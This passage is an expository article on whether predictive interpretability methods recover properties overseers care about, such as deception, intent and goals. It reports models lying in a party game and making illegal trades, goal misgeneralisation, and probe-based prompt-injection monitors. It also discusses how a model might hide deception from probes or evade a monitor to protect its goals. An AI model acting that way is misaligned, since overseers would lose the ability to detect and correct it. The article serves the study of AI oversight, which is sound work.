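# Does a predictive objective pick out the right abstraction for oversight?

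## Background: activations, features and what overseers want to know

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. One family of interpretability methods summarises a network's internal state in a limited set of variables, chosen by how well they predict what the network will do next. People who oversee AI systems usually want to know whether a model is deceiving them, what it intends by an action, and which goals it would pursue if circumstances changed. The question is when the variables chosen for prediction match the ones overseers care about, and when a method that rewards prediction alone will select a different summary that predicts equally well.

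### Activations, features and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to the list it received. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that an activation halfway up the stack is therefore a running total of the contributions so far.

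Single entries in such lists are hard to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers instead look for features, which are variables computed from the whole activation. Most often, a feature is the strength of one direction in activation space, calculated by multiplying each number in the list by a fixed weight and adding the results. If a set of weights gives a large sum at the last word of "We drove across the Golden Gate Bridge", but a sum near zero when the text is about a dentist fitting a bridge, those weights define a candidate feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

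Someone who already has a few hundred sentences, and knows which of them mention the landmark, can find a direction like this with a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled activations to read off one chosen property. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It has an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into feature strengths $f_i(x)$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up one direction $d_i$ per feature, each scaled by its strength:

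$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i \qquad\qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

Here $b$ is a constant offset. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second term penalises feature strength and so pushes most features to zero on any given token. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that the AI company Anthropic released that year. The largest had about 34 million features, and in all three fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One of the 34 million responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It did so in several languages, and also in images, although the SAE had trained on text only. The team then held the feature at ten times its highest observed value, and the model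 began to identify itself as the bridge. Setting a variable from outside in this way is an intervention. It can separate a feature that drives behaviour from one that merely accompanies it. (Causal abstraction, a stricter standard, requires that interventions on a whole simplified model match interventions on the network.)

An SAE produces numbered directions without labels. To label one, such as the bridge feature, a person or another language model has to look at the passages that activate it.

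### Reconstruction and prediction

The SAE loss is a reconstruction objective, which rewards variables for rebuilding the activations they were computed from. A predictive objective rewards variables for forecasting something that comes later. Squared reconstruction error penalizes omitting any part of an activation in proportion to that part's size, even if the network never goes on to use it, whereas a forecasting loss penalizes omitting information only if it would have improved the forecast.

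The three main targets for a predictive objective are later activations, later text and later behaviour. Temporal Feature Analysis, from *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025), belongs to the first group because it splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new.

The other two targets appear together in a system by Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. Its subject model, meaning the model under interpretation, is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers cut web passages into three consecutive stretches of 16 tokens each, and the subject model processes the first two. An encoder takes its activations on the middle stretch and keeps, for each token, only the 16 strongest of 32,768 possible features. A second language model, the decoder, receives those features but never the activations themselves, and has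 to predict the final stretch token by token. Writing $s_t$ for the tokens of that stretch and $E(a)$ for the features that got through, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p\,(s_t \mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1},\,E(a))$$

The cap of 16 is a bottleneck that limits how much information the encoder can pass to the decoder. The encoder can keep only some of it, and is trained to keep what improves the forecast.

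Huang and colleagues then trained the decoder to answer questions about the subject model, such as what it assumes about a user's marital status, using answers inferred from the model's consistent behaviour. They kept the encoder fixed during this stage, so the training changed only how the decoder used the features, which text prediction alone had selected. The text to be predicted was the real continuation of the web page, which may differ from what the subject model would have written. Training the decoder to match the subject model's own predictions instead gave similar, slightly worse results.

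### What an overseer wants to know

An overseer's variable is a property of a system that a supervisor wants to know about. The usual examples are deception, intent and goals. These everyday words need more exact definitions before anyone can check a feature against them.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a test for intent. An agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he had been certain to get the money anyway, he would have had no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get it. If the car had been certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still have lit the fire, so its destruction was a side effect, even though he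 foresaw it.

The test also covers means to an end. A robot that fetches coffee must obtain beans, work the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. It intends each step, including the resistance, because it would skip any step that was going to happen anyway. Ward and colleagues refine the definition to cover agents that act for several reasons, none sufficient alone, and make it depend on what the agent believes. Under this definition, a man who sets out to kill his uncle and accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle did not intend that death.

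Intent is awkward for a forecaster because its definition is counterfactual. It concerns what the agent would have preferred under a guarantee that nobody gave in most recorded cases. Ward and colleagues also offer a version based on behaviour alone, in which an observer watches how the agent adapts when someone fixes the outcome. They prove it equivalent to the version based on beliefs and preferences, but only for an agent that adapts optimally to changes in its environment and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so, which are strong assumptions to make about a language model.

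*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) defines deception, following earlier work by Ward and others, as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. Formally, one agent deceives another about a statement when it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the statement, and the deceiver does not believe it. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had seen that the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it seen that the statement was false.

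They illustrate this with a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows its type and either defends or retreats. An opponent sees the move but not the type, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only if it retreats. A weak signaller gets 2 by bluffing, but would get only 1 by retreating because it would be attacked.

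The bluff meets all the conditions for deception. The opponent acts as it would on seeing strength, but the signaller is not strong. The signaller intends the opponent to hold off, because it would retreat and collect 3 if that were guaranteed. The signaller also does not believe itself strong, since it defends whatever its type. This last condition does not require the deceiver to believe the opposite of what it conveys, so a system that makes assertions with no regard for their truth can qualify.

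On this account, deception depends partly on things outside the deceiver, namely what the victim believes and the facts that make that belief false. A feature computed from a model's activations can at best track what the model represents as true, what it predicts the listener will conclude, and what it aims to bring about.

An overseer wants to know what goals a system would pursue in situations nobody has seen yet, and its past behavior can be a poor guide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) names this failure and stresses that the agent remains competent. It still gets past the obstacles but heads for the wrong thing. During training, "reach the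 coin" and "reach that spot" required exactly the same moves, so a variable representing either goal would have predicted them perfectly.

Researchers cannot yet predict in general which of several such goals an agent will pursue in a new setting. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem by training agents to seek one object, or two objects in successive stages. It then places them in unfamiliar environments with two objects and counts how often they choose each. Researchers also disagree about whether even unlimited evidence of this sort could identify an agent's goals.

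### The shortage of labels

If overseers had reliable examples of each property, they could train a probe for it instead of using a predictive objective. For deception, they mostly lack such examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds are useful but seem insufficient alone. The definitions above suggest that this is because no one can label a false statement as deception without already knowing what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve.

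Other properties cannot be labelled because the labellers cannot observe them. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measured the sunshine, so the developers cannot check answers about it, and their feedback cannot depend directly on how sunny it was. More data of the same kind does not help. In another of their examples, an autonomous drone streams its laser scans to a human operator, who can see every point but cannot interpret them.

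The oldest difficulty is that nobody has identified all the dangers yet. Barez and colleagues recommend probes and other supervised methods when the property of interest is known beforehand, and regard SAEs as suited to open exploration, where the aim is to find out which features exist.

All this makes an objective without labels attractive. A predictive objective needs none because what happens next shows whether each forecast was right, which is why Huang and colleagues could pretrain on ordinary web text. But a low training loss shows only that the forecasts are accurate. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for reconstruction, calling their loss only a proxy for the interpretable features they wanted.

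### Absent, mixed or unrecognised

A set of variables can fail an overseer in three ways.

Information about a property may be absent from the features because the network never computed the property, or because the activations contained it and the method discarded it. The SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in its activations, and a person who sees only the features misses anything that lay solely in the remainder. But a missing feature does not prove that the information is missing. Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though the model could list them all. They point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City without a feature of its own.

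In that case the information is present but mixed with other things. A more misleading case is feature absorption, which Barez and colleagues describe with an SAE feature for words that start with S. The feature behaves as its label suggests except on the word "short", where it stays at zero because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. The information is still present, and a classifier with access to all the features could learn the exception, but an overseer who monitored only the S feature would miss it. If the feature stood for deceit instead of a letter, the gaps might fall on exactly the examples nobody thought to test.

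The information may also be isolated but not recognisable, because one variable tracks the property well but its label describes something else. Labels can mislead. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the decoder had to say what gender the subject model assumed a user to be, and the answer was male. The relevant active features included one labelled "the token 'Jeff'", in names or places, and one for the name Luis. Neither name had an evident connection to the conversation, which was about hormonal imbalances.

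*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found the problem in features related to deception. The team had 38 models play a party game as the secret leader of one faction, at the point where the other players demand to know their allegiance. Every model lied at least once. Among the SAE features the team examined for a Gemma model, those with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one, for secrecy in interactions, responded reliably. In a separate insider-trading test with 149 prompts, the overall pattern of activity across unlabelled features did separate the responses in which a Llama model made the illegal trade from those in which it refused.

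This evidence is weaker than it looks because the two tests used different scenarios and different models. The second test also separated groups of responses using many features at once, so it did not isolate one unnamed feature for deception. Where labels were available, the features that differed most between the groups concerned securities regulation and financial transactions, which may reflect the wording of the prompts more than any dishonesty. The lying game does show that a feature with "deception" in its label may not detect deception. Templeton and colleagues had warned of the converse error of concluding that a model lies because it has a feature for lies. The feature may only represent the concept of lying.

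A researcher can tell the three failures apart with a modest number of trustworthy labels, by training one probe on the raw activations and another on the method's variables. If only the probe on the raw activations works, the method has probably discarded the information. If both work but no single variable matches the property, the information is mixed across variables. If one variable does match, its name shows whether an overseer would have known to look there. More labels can also repair the last two failures, by teaching a classifier how to combine the variables or by correcting a name, but they cannot restore information that the variables no longer contain.

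## Methods that choose variables by predicting activations

The information a set of variables retains depends on the loss used to train them. Predictive Concept Decoders are trained to predict text, but several other methods choose variables by how well they predict other activations, either at other tokens or at later layers. One of these methods trains the subject model itself to predict its own next activation.

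### What the SAE loss assumes about time

An SAE reads one activation at a time. Over a passage of $T$ tokens its loss is therefore a sum of $T$ separate terms,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\lVert x_t-\hat{x}_t\rVert^2+\lambda R(f_t)\Big)$$

where $f_t$ is the list of feature strengths at token $t$ and $R$ is the sparsity penalty. Lubana and colleagues prove that this sum contains an assumption about language. Minimising a squared error plus a penalty amounts to finding the most probable feature strengths given the activations, if one reads the penalty as the negative logarithm of a prior (how probable each combination of strengths was before anyone looked at the activations). Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product:

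$$P(f_1,\dots,f_T)\;\propto\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}\exp\big(-\lambda R(f_t)\big)$$

Variables whose joint probability factorises like this are independent. Every factor also has the same form, so the expected number of active features under the prior is the same at the five-hundredth token as at the first. The proof extends to SAEs that cap the number of active features instead of penalising their strength.

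Real text breaks both assumptions. A sentence about Harry Potter usually follows another sentence about Harry Potter, and the activations reflect this. Lubana and colleagues also estimated the number of independent directions the activations occupy at each position, and found that it rises steadily through a passage. They prove that if the cap on active features is lower than the number of directions in which activations vary locally, an accurate SAE has to describe some neighbouring activations with different sets of features. The SAE then makes a gradual change in the subject model look like a series of unrelated switches.

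The proof concerns the loss, and a trained SAE can depart from its prior. The subject model's attention mixes earlier tokens into each activation before the SAE receives it, so the SAE's features can still follow context. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured this effect in two small language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. After a standard SAE feature fired, later activations stayed aligned with its direction for longer in real documents than in sequences pieced together from unrelated sentences. Adding in the feature strengths from earlier tokens also reduced the SAE's reconstruction error, but only when those tokens came from the same document, so the SAE still misses some of the information available from context.

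### Temporal Feature Analysis

Temporal Feature Analysis allows for this dependence by splitting each activation in two. It writes

$$x_t \approx D\,p_t + D\,n_t$$

where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions, $p_t$ is the predictable code and $n_t$ the novel code. An attention step computes $p_t$ as a weighted average over the earlier tokens:

$$p_t=\sum_{s<t} a_{ts}\,v_s,\qquad a_{ts}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{s<t}a_{ts}=1$$

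Each $v_s$ comes from the earlier activation $x_s$. The weight $a_{ts}$ depends on how well $x_s$ matches a query, and the query comes from the current activation $x_t$. An ordinary SAE encoder then reads what is left over, $x_t-Dp_t$, and keeps a few features as $n_t$. Training minimises

$$\sum_t\Big(\lVert x_t-D(p_t+n_t)\rVert^2+\lambda R(n_t)\Big)$$

The sparsity penalty now applies only to the novel code, so the method assumes independence over time only for that code. Lubana and colleagues admit that this assumption may be wrong there too.

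In Temporal Feature Analysis, $x_t$ supplies the query, so the predictable code contains only material from the past, but the current activation determines which material is selected. Suppose a story has mentioned a dog and a lake, and the next sentence could be about either. A forecaster that stops at the previous token has to spread its prediction over both. Temporal Feature Analysis already has the activation for "dog" and can give most of the weight to the earlier passage about the dog. An abrupt return to an old topic can therefore count as predictable, although nobody could have foreseen it, so someone watching an agent for sudden changes of plan can't rely on the novel code as a measure of surprise.

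The loss has no term for forecasting error either. It scores the sum of the two codes, which compete to explain the activation. In Lubana and colleagues' training runs, the novel code dominates at first because reconstruction is easier, and the predictable code then takes over if training goes well. In many runs on Llama models, the novel code suddenly dominated instead, until the team changed how it enforced sparsity. They suggest a cleaner design, in which one loss term trains the predictable code to reconstruct the activation on its own and another trains the novel code to reconstruct the remainder. That would end the competition, though a true forecast would also need a query that does not use $x_t$.

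The same caution applies to their finding that 500 tokens of context explain up to 80% of the variance in an activation. They got this figure by finding the weighted sum of the 500 previous activations that came closest to the current one, which requires knowing the current one. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 entries, so 500 unrelated vectors would already explain about 22% of the variance in a random one. Context explains much more than that, but 80% is an upper limit for forecasts that are weighted sums of past activations, and no forecaster in the paper reaches it. When they trained a version with only the predictable code, it explained 40% of the variance on web text, compared with 79% for both the full method and the best standard SAE.

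#### What the two codes contain

Lubana and colleagues used a Fourier transform to separate the activations over each story into slow-changing and fast-changing parts. They then compared each part with each code, using a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the same tokens resemble each other in both representations.

| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
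| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Standard SAEs (three kinds) | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

The two codes are clearly divided, but the slow, predictable code is not the larger one by every measure. On web text it made up about 80% of the reconstruction by vector length, yet on its own it explained only 17% of the variance, compared with 66% for the novel code. Most of what distinguishes one token's activation from another's is therefore in the novel code, which an SAE encoder produces. The predictable code is slow partly because of the architecture, since an average over many earlier tokens can hardly change fast.

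To test the method on events, the team had GPT-5 write 50 short stories with sharp breaks between episodes and label where each episode began. Tokens from the same episode had much more similar predictable codes than tokens from different episodes. The novel codes and standard SAE codes generally had low similarity even within an episode, and their clusters mostly grouped repeated words, such as all instances of "and".

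Another test used garden-path sentences, which readers tend to misparse at first. In "The old man the boat", "the old" is the subject and "man" is the verb. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions ("The sailors man the boat") and measured how similar the codes for subject, verb and object were. The predictable code gave almost the same similarities in both versions, while the SAE codes changed a great deal. They conclude that the predictable code holds the correct parse. The clustering of individual sentences supports this conclusion, but the similarity scores are weaker evidence, because a code that changes slowly would give similar scores for both versions whether or not it contained the grammar.

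The paper's only intervention is more informative. The researchers placed nine words on a three-by-three grid and gave Gemma-2-2B a 500-token random walk over them. The model can infer from such a walk which words are neighbours. The researchers then edited the predictable code for the last token, replacing its grid position with another word's, and checked whether the model predicted the new word's neighbours. It did so for four of the nine words. The same edit to the novel code worked for two of those four, and with standard SAE codes it had essentially no effect. The predictable code can therefore capture something the model uses, though the edit failed for most of the grid.

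#### A less favourable retest

Luo and colleagues retrained Temporal Feature Analysis alongside their own method, using equal amounts of training data and dictionaries of 16,384 features. On Gemma-2-2B, Temporal Feature Analysis explained 62% of the variance, against 73% for a standard SAE. Automatic descriptions of its novel features also predicted their activity less well, scoring 0.78 against 0.87. Its attention module adds about a billion parameters to a dictionary of 75 million, so it may need more training data than it received in this equal-data comparison. Luo and colleagues were also promoting a rival method. Still, the parity that Lubana and colleagues reported evidently depends on the training set-up.

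The retest also shows that the predictable code would be hard to read. On an average token of Gemma-2-2B, the full code had about 3,700 non-zero entries, compared with about 20 for the standard SAE. When only the 20 largest entries were kept, Temporal Feature Analysis explained 29% of the variance. Lubana and colleagues point out that their predictable codes vary along only 20 to 30 independent directions within a passage. That makes the code geometrically simple, but it still isn't a short list of features that a person could label one by one. They ran their automatic labelling only on the novel code.

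#### Tests of safety properties

Lubana and colleagues tested no safety property. The nearest thing in the paper is a novel feature labelled "Manipulation", which they list with "Optimism", "University" and "Slang" to show that ordinary labelling tools still work. They did not measure whether it detects manipulation by the model, and it belongs to the novel code, so it is not evidence for prediction. They also show that the predictable code separates a user's words from an assistant's in chat transcripts. That could help an overseer, but the transcript normally shows who is speaking.

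Luo and colleagues did run a safety test on features that persist over time, though they left Temporal Feature Analysis out of it. Their Persistent SAE gives each feature a memory,

$$h_{j,t}=r_j\,h_{j,t-1}+(1-r_j)\,a_{j,t}$$

where $a_{j,t}$ is the strength of feature $j$ at the current token, $h_{j,t}$ is a running average of that strength, and training sets the rate $r_j$. The decoder rebuilds the current activation from the running averages. This is still a reconstruction objective, and it learns a long memory for a feature only when the memory helps to rebuild later activations.

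The test concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. The researchers took records of a Llama-3.3-70B agent doing banking, travel and office tasks, and ran Gemma-2-2B on them as an outside monitor. They trained a probe at the last token of the untrusted text to tell injections from harmless content, then applied it unchanged at positions up to 350 tokens later. Standard SAE features and the fast features of the Persistent SAE worked best at the injection, but their accuracy fell towards chance with distance. The slowest 1% of features kept a clearer signal. Pushing the monitor's activations along a direction built from those slow features also made the monitor more likely to answer that an injection had occurred.

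This is evidence that memory helps when an overseer must track a variable beyond the sentence that set it. It does not show that prediction is the way to get that memory. The probe needed labels, the researchers used only failed attacks, and the features described the monitor's activations rather than those of the agent under attack.

Memory can come from a still simpler rule. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds a loss term that pushes a chosen group of features to agree on neighbouring tokens and does not apply to the rest. Rewarding agreement is different from rewarding prediction. In a countdown from ten to one, for example, the current number is perfectly predictable but changes at every step. A feature that tracked the number would help with prediction, but a rule that rewards agreement would penalise it.

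### Prediction across layers

A method can also predict forwards through the layers of the network, at the same token. A transcoder does this for one block of the subject model. Its input is the activation that enters a feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Its target is the block's output:

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x)-\hat{y}(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

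Here $\hat{y}(x)$ is a sum of feature directions, as in an SAE. The result is a sparse substitute for the block that researchers can use to trace how features in one layer produce features in the next. Encoding information that the block ignores does not reduce this loss, even if another part of the network uses it.

An end-to-end SAE reconstructs an activation like any SAE, but it is trained on how the reconstruction affects the subject model's output. Researchers put the reconstruction back into the model, run the remaining layers, and penalise the difference between the original next-token probabilities and the new ones. Some versions also compare the activations in the layers before the output. Training therefore keeps the features that affect the output.

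This can help or hurt an overseer. It removes detail that the model never uses, which makes the remaining features more relevant to behaviour. But suppose a model recognises that it is being tested and answers just as it otherwise would on every passage in the training set. Dropping "this is a test" from the rebuilt activation would not change the output on any of those passages, so the loss would not penalise the omission, whereas an ordinary reconstruction loss would.

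### Training the subject model to predict itself

All these methods take the subject model as it is. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, alter its training instead. Their method, NextLat, adds a small network $g$ that receives the model's final-layer activation $h_t$ and the next token $s_{t+1}$, and predicts the next activation. The whole system minimises

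$$-\log p(s_{t+1}\mid h_t)\;+\;\alpha\,\ell\big(g(h_t,s_{t+1}),\,h_{t+1}\big)\;+\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

The first term is ordinary next-token training. In the second, $\ell$ measures the distance between the predicted and the actual activation. The third requires the predicted activation to give the same next-token probabilities as the actual one. The model could make the next activation trivial to predict by making all activations alike. Next-token training discourages this, and the researchers discourage it further by treating $h_{t+1}$ as a fixed target, so that training moves the prediction towards the activation and never the reverse.

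Training produces a changed model but no list of features, and $g$ can be discarded afterward. Anyone who wants to know what the activations contain still needs a probe, and therefore labels.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if the model predicts both the next token and the next activation perfectly, $h_t$ becomes a belief state, a summary of the past that is sufficient to predict all later text. This is because $h_t$ determines the probabilities of the next token. Given that token, $g$ supplies $h_{t+1}$, which determines the probabilities of the token after it, and so on. Ordinary next-token training doesn't guarantee a belief state, because attention lets the model look up earlier tokens when it needs them, so the current activation can be an incomplete summary.

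One of their tests used simulated taxi rides through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. Every model learned to make legal turns. When the researchers forced random detours, a model with ordinary training still completed 85% of its routes correctly, and NextLat completed 95%. The NextLat model's activations also occupied far fewer dimensions, about 53 compared with 160. Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several later tokens at once and has no objective for activations, did almost as well, completing 95% of the routes with about 58 dimensions. NextLat had a clearer lead when the researchers tested whether a model gives identical continuations after two routes to the same corner with the same destination. It did so in 71% of cases, compared with 64% for multi-token prediction and 65% for ordinary training.

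The advantage was larger on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, when each method predicted only one step further than usual. NextLat solved 55% of the problems and multi-token prediction solved 39%. With eight steps, they solved 59% and 57%. On general language benchmarks, with models of 1.3 billion parameters, NextLat averaged at best 59.2%, compared with 58.8% for ordinary training. Teoh and colleagues did not study how the resulting activations are organised, which an overseer would need to know.

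#### The grid-navigation experiment

In 2026 a researcher tested whether this kind of training makes a model easier to monitor. Small transformers moved around a grid and received only their own moves and the pattern of walls around them, so they had to keep track of their position. The researcher trained some on the next token alone and others with NextLat or one of two forms of multi-token prediction, then froze each model and trained a linear probe to read off its exact position.

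The probe scored about 0.71 with ordinary training and about 0.95 with the longer-horizon objectives. A stronger, nonlinear probe could not recover the missing position from the ordinary model, which suggests that the information was absent from the activation rather than present in a form the first probe couldn't read. When the researcher made the models four times larger, the ordinary model became harder to read and the gap widened.

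NextLat did no better than multi-token prediction. Its more compact activations did not help either, since the objective with the most spread-out activations allowed the monitor with the fewest dimensions. The benefit seems to come from looking ahead in general. It also depends on what the monitor is used to find out. In the researcher's first versions of the task, the present input was enough to determine the answer, and every model scored equally well. Looking ahead helped only once the answer depended on earlier inputs.

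#### Whether a model would keep deception readable

The researcher argues that the result provides no evidence about deception or hidden goals, because a model has an incentive not to represent such things and a predictive objective gives it no reason to expose them.

The claim about incentives needs an assumption that the grid example does not provide. Training changes a network's weights to lower the loss, so it favours hiding something only if the loss depends on what a monitor finds. This could happen if developers penalised the model whenever a probe flagged it, or kept retraining until the probe stopped flagging it. A capable model that knew about the monitor might also try to evade it to protect its goals. Without some such incentive, a model has no more reason to hide a lie than to hide its position on a grid.

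A model that did not represent a lie at all would also predict less well. Suppose an assistant tells a user that it has deleted a file when it has not, and has to stay consistent with that claim thirty messages later. What it writes then depends on both the claim and the fact. If its training includes such conversations, an activation that satisfied the theorem would have to contain whatever distinguishes this case from an honest one. The theorem does not require the activation to contain differences that have no effect on the training text. A goal that led to the same actions throughout training, as with the coin that always lay in the same place, could be missing from a perfect belief state. The truth of a statement could also be missing if the model makes such statements regardless of whether they are true.

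The activation may also describe someone else's deception rather than the model's own. In ordinary pretraining, the model predicts text that people wrote, so it helps to represent that a character in a novel is lying, but not whether the model itself is honest. Representing its own plans helps the model predict text only when it trains on records of its own behaviour, as it does in reinforcement learning. Teoh and colleagues leave combining NextLat with reinforcement learning for future work.

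The other half of the researcher's reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on a motive. The theorem guarantees that the information is in the activation, but not that a linear probe can find it. The network $g$ is nonlinear, so it can carry a fact forward as easily in a nonlinear encoding as in a linear one. If two encodings allow the same predictions, the loss doesn't favour the one that a person can read. Position on the grid turned out to be readable, but that result comes from one task.

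As a next step, the researcher proposes a small simulated environment in which a model uses tools. The researcher would use probes to test whether the user has permitted an action, and whether an instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A model needs to track both to do its job properly. The experimenter sets both in advance and so can label every token correctly, which nobody can yet do for deception.

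## What a compressed predictor keeps and what it drops

A bottleneck forces a predictive method to discard part of each activation. If training works well, the method discards whatever contributes least to the forecast. In simple cases, we can calculate what that will be from how closely each property is tied to the future and how often it varies. The result doesn't depend on how much a property matters to an overseer.

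### Mutual information and the information bottleneck

Entropy, written $H$, measures how uncertain a variable is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

Here $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after learning $X$. The mutual information is zero if the two variables are independent and 1 bit if both record the same fair coin toss. It cannot exceed the entropy of either variable.

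Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, used this quantity to define a good summary. They look for a code $Z$, computed from a signal $X$, that contains as little information about $X$ as possible and as much as possible about a second variable $Y$:

$$\text{minimise}\quad I(X;Z)-\beta\,I(Z;Y)$$

Gaining one bit about $Y$ justifies storing up to $\beta$ bits about $X$. At $\beta=0$, the best code maps every signal to the same point, and the code becomes more detailed as $\beta$ grows.

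The method leaves the choice of $Y$ to the user. In one of Tishby and colleagues' examples, a speech recording, $Y$ could be the transcript, which makes the words relevant, or the speaker's identity, which makes the voice relevant. They present choosing $Y$ as an improvement on older compression theory, which required the user to specify in advance how bad every possible error would be. Nobody can do that for speech, but transcripts are easy to get. An overseer who wants $Y$ to be deception has few reliable labels.

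A predictive objective avoids the problem by putting the future in place of $Y$:

$$\text{minimise}\quad I(\text{past};Z)-\beta\,I(Z;\text{future})$$

*Variational Predictive Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, 2019) treats this trade-off as a general description of learning, in which the past is the training data, the future is later data from the same source, and the code is what the learner retains. Predictive Concept Decoders make a similar trade-off, but they cap the number of active features instead of penalizing each bit.

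Two codes of the same size can differ greatly in how well they predict. Palmer, Marre and colleagues (2015), in *Predictive information in a sensory population*, studied how cells in a salamander's retina respond to a bar that drifts across a screen and receives random kicks. They calculated that 0.42 bits about the bar's past give 0.40 bits about its future if they mainly record its position, but only 0.18 if they mainly record its velocity. An efficient predictor limited to 0.42 bits would therefore be vague about velocity, even if its user wanted to know the velocity.

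### A toy calculation with topic and intent

Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, solved the problem exactly for variables that follow a joint bell curve. The best code consists of separate components, which enter one at a time as $\beta$ rises. Each enters at $\beta=1/(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the share of the component's variance that the future leaves unexplained. For a single quantity whose past and future values have correlation $\rho$, that share is $1-\rho^2$, so the threshold is

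$$\beta_c=\frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

The first small fraction of a bit stored about the past provides $\rho^2$ times that amount of information about the future, so storing it is worthwhile only if $\beta\rho^2$ is greater than 1. The best code is empty whenever $\beta$ is 1 or less, because a code can't contain more information about the future than about the past it came from.

Suppose two independent numbers describe a conversation, one for its topic and one for the model's intent. The correlations below are invented for illustration and are not estimates for any real model.

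| | Topic | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between past and future | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Threshold for entering the code | $\beta\approx1.11$ | $\beta\approx11.1$ |
| Information the past holds about the future | 1.68 bits | 0.07 bits |

For any $\beta$ between 1.11 and 11.1, the code carries information about topic and none about intent. Above its threshold, a component takes up $\tfrac12\log_2\big((\beta-1)\rho^2/(1-\rho^2)\big)$ bits, which for topic is about 3.3 when $\beta$ reaches 11.1. An ideal code with fewer than about 3.3 bits uses all of them to record topic more precisely and records nothing about intent.

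The omission would also be hard to notice from the training loss, since knowing the intent would improve the forecast by at most 0.07 bits. *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model*, a 2026 paper by Yongchao Huang, proposes testing whether older history still improves the forecast once the compressed code is known. This test can reveal lost predictive information, but in this example it would have to detect a very small improvement. It would not detect the loss of a property that has no effect on the future.

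The Gaussian result also gives a reason to favour prediction. The thresholds depend on correlations, not variance, so a property that is faint in the activations but persists through a conversation can enter the code early. A reconstruction objective would prioritise whatever has high variance, including noise. In *VJEPA* (2026), Yongchao Huang tested this on a small simulated system with a "noisy TV", a strong signal that is irrelevant and unpredictable. The predictive models filtered it out, while models trained to reconstruct their input failed. Whether prediction helps an overseer therefore depends partly on how strongly intent at one point in a conversation correlates with what follows, which researchers could measure if they had labels.

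### Slow features crowd out fast ones

In experiments, trained networks also tend to retain information about things that persist. Most of these experiments use joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), in which an encoder turns each video frame into a representation and a predictor forecasts the next frame's representation. Training compares the forecast with the actual representation, without reconstructing the pixels. A further penalty stops the encoder from giving every frame the same representation.

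Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, trained JEPAs on a million short sequences of a dot moving over a distracting background. The background changed at every frame in some sequences and stayed fixed for all 17 frames in others. They then trained a linear probe to read the dot's position from the representation. The JEPAs did well with changing backgrounds, and needed less tuning than a model trained on reconstruction. They failed with fixed backgrounds, though the reconstruction model still found the dot at all but the highest noise levels.

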